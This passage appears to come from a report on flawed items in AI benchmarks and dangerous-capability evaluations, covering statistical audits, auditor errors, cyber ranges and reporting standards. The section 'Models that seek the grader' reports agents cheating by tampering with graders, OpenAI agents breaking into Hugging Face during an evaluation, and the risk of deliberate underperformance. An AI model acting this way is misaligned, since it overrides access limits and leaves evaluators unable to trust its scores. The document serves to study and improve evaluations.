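| Underspecified prompt | The two missing sympy bugs | An underspecified question, such as the one on fusion ignition |
| Misleading prompt | One space or two in OpenLibrary | A headline that conflicts with the criteria, as in Kalshi's student debt market |
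| Low-coverage test | An incomplete repair that passes | Imbalanced outcomes, where the evidence can establish only one of the answers |
| Wrong reference answer | Many FrontierMath problems | A mistaken resolution |
| Answer that experts can't settle | The 689 uncertain items in Humanity's Last Exam | A question resolved as Ambiguous |
| Broken environment | Memory limits in Terminal-Bench | A named source that stops publishing |

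Overly strict tests fit the comparison with forecasting questions least well, because forecasters can read the resolution criteria before they answer, while hidden tests are deliberately kept from the system being evaluated. A clairvoyant given only the pylint bug report could describe every correct repair and still not know which function name the tests required.

Low-coverage tests can prove that a repair is wrong, but not that it is right. Metaculus annuls questions with the same kind of imbalance because it can't create the missing evidence. Evaluators can often create it by writing more tests and running them on saved repairs.

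Evaluators can also fix most of the faults that lead tournaments to annul questions, because a benchmark's owner can correct the instructions and retest the same model on the item. Rewording a forecasting question doesn't help once the event is over, because nobody can then make an honest forecast of it.

### Correcting, removing, marking and retiring

How much work a correction takes depends on which part of the item was wrong. If only the reference answer changes, evaluators can regrade the old responses. If the wording changes, they have to rerun every model, and some older models may no longer be available. Corrections also make it harder to compare new scores with earlier ones. GPT-5 scored 29% on the original easier tiers of FrontierMath, and Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected ones, an apparent gain of 58 points. If no model could pass a faulty problem, and 43% of the problems were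 faulty, then GPT-5 scored about 51% on the sound ones, and the real gain was closer to 36 points.

Removing flawed questions takes less work than fixing them, but it can change what a benchmark measures. The private part of FrontierMath's Tier 4 now has 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points of the score. Dropping all 689 uncertain items from Humanity's Last Exam would remove a large part of its engineering and humanities questions.

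Zhai and colleagues published the uncertain items separately, with a note on the kind of expert needed to settle each one. These items can still be repaired later, just as Metaculus can resolve a question a second time. Metaculus doesn't score Ambiguous questions, but Zhai and colleagues seem to have kept the uncertain items in the full set when they calculated the scores above, since the overall gains match those from the repaired items alone.

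Retirement makes the most sense for SWE-bench Verified, because better tests would not remove the answers from models' training data. SWE-Bench Pro belongs to Scale AI, so OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation but not correct the tasks. Benchmarks can also remain in use after a developer stops reporting scores on them, and *TestJack* still included both in October 2026.

Numbered versions let benchmark owners make corrections without hiding them. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available beside the second. The Terminal-Bench team used AI agents to collect evidence of faults and propose repairs. Its maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs, and the team released the accepted ones as version 2.1. The team now requires that both a known correct solution and the grader run reliably within the benchmark's limits.

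The Center for AI Safety left the original Humanity's Last Exam in place and started HLE-Rolling, a copy that it keeps correcting. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a version researchers can move to once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so a model's score could fall from one version to the next even if every correction helped it. Readers would need separate scores on the corrected and the replaced questions to tell the two effects apart.

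A benchmark's version number has to cover the environment as well as the items. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software, environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can process) in its own setup for SWE-bench Verified. Scores improved significantly, although the upgrade didn't correct the bug reports or tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the change as version 2.0.0. Epoch reran the main models, and its default graph leaves out all earlier results.

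## Finding flawed items, and the errors of audits

MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, has about 14,000 items in 57 subjects. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes to resolve each forecasting question, and at that pace one person would take about 3,000 hours to check every MMLU item. Auditors therefore look for signs that an item is flawed and have experts check mainly the items that show them. Most of these signs come from answers that models have already given.

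### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

Suppose four models, ordered from weakest to strongest, answer five items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D (strongest) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

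On the first four items, each model passes everything the weaker ones pass and one more. Only the two weakest models, A and B, pass item 5, so its correlation with the number of other items passed is −0.89. A wrong reference answer would explain this if A and B made the same mistake as the item's author. But four models are too few to tell, because if two of the four had passed at random, they would have been the two weakest one time in six.

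Item response theory (IRT), which Bo and colleagues used on forecasters, turns the pattern into a formula. In the basic version, the chance that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the pass rate rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above that level passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%. Software estimates every *θ*, *b* and *a* together from the full record of passes and failures. Item 5 would need a negative *a*, because its pass rate falls as ability rises.

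Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer use a longer version in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*:

P(pass) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The floor *c* allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model would match the reference answer, so it should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for an item whose reference answer is wrong. They fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if *d* = 0 fitted better.

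They applied this test to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874. GPT-5.4 then judged the reference answers after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. With subjective items left out, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. However, 3% of some 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, so the test flagged only a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 classified as mislabelled or subjective.

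An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out errors common to the whole panel. Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves, apart from those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a reference answer when the item had no single best answer.

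Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had human experts check the flags. They reason that if a model's average score is a fair summary of its ability, models that pass one item should also tend to pass the others. They measure this in three ways:

- The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the skills behind two pass-or-fail items are related. They average it over all the pairs that include a given item.
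- Item scalability compares an item's association with all the others to what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation compares passing the item with the model's total score.

Experts reviewed the 50 items with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%). In the mathematics set GSM8K, they found 16 flawed items that an earlier revision had missed.

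One flawed item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, was a request in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". It was meant to test whether models would produce a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang meaning of "bird" (a woman) wrote about birds and did better than models that understood the request.

The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 items, so nearly all the cost is in running the models and paying the experts. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. The owner of a private benchmark may have results from only a few models.

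Answer patterns can't expose a flaw in an item that every model passes, and they can also flag sound items. On a hard question with four options, weak models may guess and be right a quarter of the time, while stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel suspect this happened with six flagged GPQA items, which they count as sound because experts had validated them. Truong and colleagues note that a benchmark testing two unrelated skills can also produce negative correlations between items, even if no item is flawed. An evaluator who deleted flagged items without review would reward the strongest models for giving the same answer, even when that answer is wrong.

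Flagged items can also show that a model has learned a benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' answers, matched 78% of the suspect labels, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them.

### Reviewing what models fail

A simpler method is to review whatever strong models get wrong, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes such an audit of 15 sets of test items. The developers collected every item that at least one of the strongest comparison models had failed. Three AI models from different companies then reviewed each item independently, and the developers removed it only if all three found a serious fault. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), and the share removed ranged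 from 0.6% of a set on Arab culture to 18.2% of a medical set. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the three reviewing models attributed the fault to a wrong reference answer.

Some faults came from translation. One item asks how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The reference answer is 130, which assumes 26 letters, but the Arabic alphabet has 28, so an Arabic reader would answer 140. Another item seems to be a translation of a GSM8K problem that Land and Bikel also flagged. The reference answer is 150 in both versions, but the correct answer is 240 in English, where two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and 120 in Arabic, where they eat four a day between them.

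Models' failure on an item is, by itself, weak evidence that the item is flawed. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items about images. No model solved 695 of them, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of those. The other 72% were apparently hard but sound. Land and Bikel, however, found 27 items that every general-purpose model in their panel got wrong, and all 27 were flawed, with 22 mislabelled and five subjective. Most of these items asked which of two answers was better. More than 100 models would almost never all miss such an item by chance, whereas a dozen can easily all fail an open question because it is difficult.

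Flagging a question only when models agree on an answer other than the key reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) describes a study that applied this rule to 87 clinical pharmacology questions, requiring two models to agree. The published rates imply that the rule found 6 of the 17 defective questions and flagged 5 sound ones.

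Yuan and colleagues used broader criteria to build a cleaner benchmark. They flagged items that no model solved, items where most answers agreed with each other but not with the reference, items whose answers were widely scattered or evenly split, and items where the grader often couldn't extract an answer. This produced 5,477 candidates. Five AI judges reviewed each candidate twice, and people then checked the ones that a majority had called defective. They removed 1,569, or 29% of the candidates.

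In the second round, each judge could see how the others had voted. This can correct an oversight, but it can also spread a mistake, as when UMA voters follow a large holder. The *Jais 3* judges worked separately, so their agreement is better evidence. But items were removed only if all three agreed, so any item that only two considered seriously flawed stayed in.

Two of the *Jais 3* judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, also appear in the report's results, so they helped decide which of their own failures would count. One or the other had the largest score gain on five of the nine benchmarks with published changes. But the advantage was small. In the medical set, Gemini gained 14.3 points, while a Qwen model that was not a judge gained 14.0.

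### The passes nobody checks

*Jais 3* acknowledges that its audit can't detect faults in items that all the selected models passed. It reports how removing items changed the scores of 34 models on nine benchmarks. Of the 306 changes, 303 were increases, and the largest fall was 0.62 points. Gemini's gain on the medical set implies that its pass rate was 78 points higher on the remaining items than on those the developers removed. The strongest models generally gained most, though the rankings hardly changed.

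Many of these increases were deserved, because the models had lost points to wrong reference answers. But a review that starts from failures will nearly always raise scores, and it can make them less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose a model really solves 850 of 1,000 items. It loses credit for 40 of those because the reference answers are wrong, and gets credit for 30 it didn't solve because the tests are incomplete, so it scores 840. Reviewers who check only the failures restore the 40, and the score rises to 880. The score was 1 percentage point too low before the review and is 3 points too high after it.

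Reviewers could estimate the other error, undeserved passes, by checking a random sample of passed items. In this example, 30 of the 840 passes (3.6%) are undeserved. If reviewers checked 100 passes and found four undeserved ones, they would estimate about 34 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 83. Checking 400 and finding 14 would narrow the interval to about 16 to 49. The evaluator could then subtract the estimate from the score without finding every bad item.

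The reviewers would need to examine the model's answer as well as the item. For a coding task, they would have to write further tests, as in *TestJack*, and that takes more work than reading the item.

Some undeserved passes take less effort to find. Yuan and colleagues gave five models the questions without the images. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the models still answered 66.7% correctly. Across all 18 source benchmarks, this check removed 9,465 items, six times as many as the search for defects. Average scores were 20.3% lower on the final benchmark than on the original pool, partly because the team had also removed items that nearly every model passed.

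In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) instead hide the question and show models only the answer options. In one example, "soda can" stands out because it is the only drink on the list. A correct choice doesn't always come from a shortcut, since the model may have inferred the question from the options. They therefore ask it to guess the question too, and flag the item only if the choice is right and the guess is wrong. Neither test can detect a wrong answer that a lenient grader accepts.

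### Errors by the auditors

Balepur and colleagues also had AI judges check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as having one right answer and avoiding vague terms. Their best judge agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time on AI benchmark items, only 8 percentage points more than a judge that never reported a flaw would have. Moore and Diana make the same point about an older tool, which was 94.1% accurate, but a tool that flagged nothing would have been 93.1% accurate.

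The judges found that every item in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, broke at least two rules. An item can break a rule about style and still have a single defensible answer, so these counts aren't comparable with the shares of broken items in other audits.

Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 items of GSM8K, along with models' responses. A human check found about 30 problems, 28 of which were caused by the grader. For example, the grader rejected "$7.00" when the reference answer was 7. The paper gives o1's precision as 98%, but a single false alarm alongside 30 correct flags would reduce precision to 97%. The 98% may be the share of all 100 items that o1 judged correctly.

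Audit software can fail without any sign in the published numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited items from five safety benchmarks to see whether two small models changed their answers when they should. They recorded the faults they found in their own software, including these five.

| What the results seemed to show | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the answer labels had no effect | On two benchmarks, the edit never reached the model |
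| A model did badly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | The software couldn't read 56% of its answers and marked them wrong |
| A model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness | The scorer had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice |
| A model got a perfect score on TruthfulQA | The correct options always came first |
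| Rewording items had no effect on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech | The scorer looked for two words among the model's 50 likeliest, usually found neither and fell back on a default |

The team introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the first one, and found it only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. Another result was ambiguous even though the software worked. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's answers didn't change when the team swapped the demographic groups. The model may have been fair, or it may have been guessing, since it scored 34% on questions with three options.

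This was one case study, so it can't show how common such faults are. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of faults, including how they found each one, what the wrong result looked like and how much the correction changed it. Keeping the log would take little extra time, but someone has to read raw outputs to find the faults, even when the totals look plausible.

### Repairs that add new flaws

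Balepur and colleagues also tested automatic repair. According to Moore and Diana, three AI models rewrote TruthfulQA items using the list of flaws the judges had detected. The share of items with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model. But the judges found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised items.

Some of those new flaws may not exist. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time on each of 19 rules, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one flaw in 62% of flawless items. Experts would have to read the revised items to find out how many the repairs had damaged.

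Firmer evidence shows that revision can introduce errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten options per question, and an AI model wrote many of the added wrong options. Land and Bikel traced one of its items to a calculus problem about a hawk dropping its prey. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but the MMLU-Pro version marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses, then copied the item and paired it with two wrong responses.

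Repairing an item can also change what it tests, and a check for writing flaws alone can miss the change. In a study that Moore and Diana review, an AI system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

### How forecasters find bad questions

Forecasters' comments take little staff time, since volunteers write them and moderators only have to read and answer. Forecasters can also explain what is wrong with a question before it resolves. A statistical check needs answers from many models, and the answer patterns it finds don't show what caused them. But it covers every item with enough answers, while forecasters may miss a flaw in an unpopular question.

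In AI testing, the closest equivalent to a tournament's comment thread is the written reasons that Land and Bikel collected from models. GPT-5.4 read up to three arguments on each side before judging an item, much as an administrator might read the comments. Evaluators could also ask models to report faults as they answer. This would add little to the cost of a test, but models might report faulty wording in items that are only difficult.

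In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) use IRT, as Bo and colleagues do, to measure people rather than to find bad questions. Their version also accounts for the time left until resolution and uses every update a person makes. They suggest that oil-price questions may discriminate poorly between forecasters because oil prices are so hard to predict, which would not be a flaw in the questions.

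The same statistics would be worse at finding wrong resolutions than at finding wrong reference answers, because luck affects how events turn out. Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance of happening. Good forecasters say 10%, weak ones say 40%, and the organisers record 2% of the outcomes wrongly. On average, 11.6 questions are recorded as Yes, and the weak forecasters score better on all of them, but only 1.8 of those resolutions, or about 16%, are wrong. Rechecking a dozen questions at 13 minutes each would still take less than three hours, so looking for questions where weak forecasters score better could be a useful way to choose which ones to review. It would miss events that happened but were recorded as No, because that error makes the good forecasters look even better.

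## Flawed items in dangerous-capability evaluations

An audit that starts from a model's failures tends to raise the model's score. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a higher score makes the model look more dangerous, so the developer may have to add safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

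### False reassurance and false alarms

An impossible task makes a model look safer than it is, while a leaky task, which a model can pass without the skill in question, makes it look more dangerous. For example, a hacking task might accidentally include the password in a file that the model can read.

A false alarm can delay a product or keep a useful tool from network defenders, while false reassurance can lead to the public release of a system that helps with serious attacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that releasing a model's weights is often irreversible, so the damage in that case may be permanent.

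Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p* from releasing it and 1 − *p* from restricting it. Restricting it is better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the developer should restrict the model long before it is sure of the danger.

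OpenAI made a decision of this kind about its Astra model before release. One way a model can reach the company's "Critical" cyber threshold is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it tested its safeguards more heavily. Impossible tasks are the more serious flaw in a test used this way because they can lead a developer to rule out a real danger.

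### Forty tasks and a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model passes at least 50% of 40 tasks. The model passes 17, or 42.5%. Reviewers then find that eight of the tasks are broken, and that the model had passed one of them.

| Treatment of the eight broken tasks | Score | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original marks | 17/40 = 42.5% | No |
| Drop the tasks | 16/32 = 50% | Yes |
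| Count them all as failures | 16/40 = 40% | No |
| Count them all as passes | 24/40 = 60% | Yes |

The last two rows give the lowest and highest scores the model could have got if all eight tasks had worked. Dropping the tasks gives 50%, which is the score the model would have got if it had passed four of the eight, the same rate as on the other tasks. That may be too high if complicated tasks are both harder to pass and more likely to be built with errors. If the model would have passed only three of the eight, its score would have been 19 out of 40, or 47.5%.

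A developer that reports only one of these scores hides the assumption that decided the result. Reporting the range from 40% to 60% shows that the test did not settle the question, and that the developer has to judge whether the model would have passed at least four of the eight. Given the costs above, the developer should add the safeguards unless it is very confident that the model would not have.

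The result can also depend on a single disputed task. If the reviewers had accepted as valid one of the seven broken tasks that the model failed, the score after dropping the others would have been 16 out of 33, or 48.5%. Reviewers who know the score and want the model released have a reason to accept that task.

In general, if *N* is the number of tasks, *S* the number of sound tasks passed and *B* the number of broken tasks, the score lies between *S*/*N* and (*S* + *B*)/*N*. This range is as wide as the share of broken tasks, so a test with 20% broken tasks can't settle any result within a few points of its threshold. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Even if the 32 sound tasks were a random sample of all similar tasks, passing 16 of them would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

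### Biology and chemistry questions

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with pathogens such as influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 48.3% and 61% for several AI models on this test, all of which outscored the human experts.

The models answered only 107 of the 279 questions, because the other 172 require images. A model that answered 65 of the 107 correctly, or 61%, could score from 23% to 85% on the full set. The score therefore applies only to problems that a scientist could describe in words. Each human expert had also answered a subset of questions specific to them, so the experts did not take the same test as the models.

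If every model beat the experts who took the test, and the weakest model scored 48.3%, then those experts agreed with the reference answers less than half the time. Many of the disagreements may be the test-takers' mistakes, since the questions are meant to be hard and virology experts reviewed them. But wrong reference answers would also lower the experts' scores, and only rechecking the disputed questions could distinguish the two causes.

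Dangerous-capability evaluations could have as high a share of flawed items as Humanity's Last Exam, where FutureHouse found faults in about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. If 29% of the reference answers in a test of weapons-related knowledge were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 71%, below a warning threshold of 75%.

Developers sometimes change a test before using it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This prevents lucky guesses, but it requires a new grader, and an audit of the original version would not reveal that grader's mistakes.

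### Cyber tasks and the wrong bug

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on past security flaws in open-source software. In the main version, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the flawed program, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The grader also runs the input on a repaired version, and awards a pass if only the flawed version crashes.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 110 of them, the description and the selected repair both concerned a different bug than the crash report did. In another 205, the repaired version still contained a bug that fitted the description, so the grader can reject a correct input because it crashes both the unrepaired and repaired versions.

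The grader can also accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. One task concerned a bug in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The model GLM-5.3 triggered a bug in a different part of the library and passed, because the repaired version happened to fix that bug too. Ding and Wu checked for this error in all of GLM-5.3's passes from one run. The table combines their counts.

| Tasks | Number | Passed | Passes judged to have triggered another bug |
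|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 (90%) | 39 (4%) |
| Inconsistent materials | 338 | 234 (69%) | 50 (21%) |
| All | 1,507 | 1,286 (85.3%) | 89 (7%) |

If the grader had rejected these 89 passes and another 10 that had too little evidence, the score would have fallen to 78.8%. But if GLM-5.3 could have passed 90% of the inconsistent tasks with sound materials, its score would have risen to 90%. The published 85.3% could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which fault has the larger effect.

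Whether the 89 passes are errors depends on what the test is for. They don't show that the model can reproduce a particular bug from a report. But any working bug would often be enough for an attacker, so someone assessing the danger might reasonably count the passes. A strict audit could remove real evidence of hacking skill and make the model look safer.

These figures depend heavily on AI reviewers. Ding and Wu ran the same model twice on each task with the same instructions, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two runs disagreed. As with FutureSearch's agents, both runs can make the same mistake. Ding and Wu acknowledge this and say their judgements about which bug each input triggered still need independent validation.

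Some results cast doubt on the difficulty labels given to challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, respectively. The labels may not match what AI models find difficult, the groups may be so small that luck matters, or some of the medium challenges may be broken.

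On another set, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Counting a challenge as solved after one success makes sense in a safety test, because an attacker can keep trying, but it increases the effect of grader errors. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of marking an unsolved challenge as solved within ten attempts.

### Cyber ranges and the Zero Energy setup error

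The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. An early failure can hide how a model would do on later steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

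On another range, The Last Ones, the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts. That rate would fall below a 50% threshold, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute also counted the steps completed, which can show where a model gets stuck in a way that a pass-or-fail result can't. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

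The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

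A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models still had no login credentials, but that the institute compared their access to an "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

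More runs would not have corrected this, because each run began with the same extra access. Expert review did not prevent it either, since a good design can still be installed incorrectly. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

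The comparison between models is probably still valid, since the error was in the range and not in how one model used it. The institute also said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That is reasonable if an attack from a foothold counts as "end-to-end", the wording in OpenAI's threshold, but the test can't support the rating if the attack must start from outside. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

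An unrelated infrastructure fault also cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Excluding that run gives 11 out of 11, while counting it as a failure gives 11 out of 12, or 92%. The choice hardly matters here, but it could in a closer test. Outages are more likely to interrupt long runs, and a model may take longer when it is doing badly, so excluding interrupted runs can remove more failures than successes.

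### Models that seek the grader

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, by interfering with the scoring or finding the expected answer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that almost all the tasks in nine of them were open to this kind of cheating. The main causes were flaws in the design of whole benchmarks, so reviewers who read the tasks one by one could miss them.

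A pass obtained by cheating is not valid evidence of the skill being tested. Counting it as a failure could also be wrong, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Evaluators can treat these attempts like the broken tasks in the 40-task example and report two scores, one counting them all as failures and the other counting them all as passes. They should also report the cheating itself, since a model that breaks into a grader has demonstrated a hacking skill, even if the task tested something else.

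METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

A model could also deliberately do badly to look safe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked GPT-5 for both problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A test that records only passes and failures would have missed this evidence.

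### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that it needed longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

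Longer tasks take more time to check. If each task takes 32 hours, two people who each try 50 tasks need 3,200 hours in total. Evaluators may therefore settle for fewer tasks or estimate how long people would take. These human times serve the same purpose as reference answers in other tests, and they can be wrong too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR's original method used the average time of people who succeeded and treated it as exact. Including people who failed raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The rate of improvement was much more stable, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

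METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. An error of that size makes little difference to a long-term forecast, but it could change whether a model is judged to have crossed a safety threshold today.

Tasks that require judgement are harder still because no program can mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. The models may lack the necessary judgement, or the researchers may have applied a standard that few human designers would meet. If the researchers also scored human designs, without knowing who wrote each design, the results would help to distinguish between these explanations.

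### Secrecy, small test sets and deadlines

Keeping test items private leaves fewer people to spot their flaws. With dangerous-capability tests, developers have an extra reason to keep items private, since publishing them could help attackers.

Independent evaluators do not always avoid this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but can't check it.

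Sometimes a conclusion depends on very few tasks. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. If that task turned out to be broken, most of the remaining evidence would have come from the developer. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

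Release schedules leave little time to repair a test. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its safety testing, on 17 November. A successful run typically took 15.4 hours. Anyone who found a serious fault in the range on the last day would have had four days to fix it, repeat the runs and interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this kind of time pressure increases the risk of errors and misjudgements.

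### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. Among other things, a developer should report:

- what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
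- the number of items, with an example
- how the grading criteria were written and checked, and how often human graders agreed
- which safeguards were active, and how many times the developer ran the test
- how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

If some of these details would be dangerous to publish, the developer should give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that several developers already share many details with such institutes, and argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

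STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet the standard by clearly describing a badly flawed evaluation. Its summary checklist has no separate entry for items that the developer dropped after seeing the results. In the 40-task example, a report could state that the test had 32 items and the model scored 50%, without mentioning the other eight.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for rigorous evaluations with valid and reproducible results. A test with many broken items would not meet that aim, but the principle doesn't specify how to score such items.

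*AIRTBench* (2025), a set of 70 challenges about attacking AI systems, reports its exclusions well. It names the two challenges it left out and explains why. One produced so much text that it distorted the measurements, and the other required physical hardware. Because only two of the 72 challenges are missing, readers can work out a model's score on the full set to within a range of less than three percentage points.

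## A quality-control procedure for AI evaluations

An evaluator could combine the controls that tournaments use with checks possible only in AI testing. The table lists ten steps in order of use. The sequence is a new proposal, as are the parts marked "new".

| Step | Closest tournament practice | Use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what counts as a pass | Resolution criteria | Common, but often incomplete |
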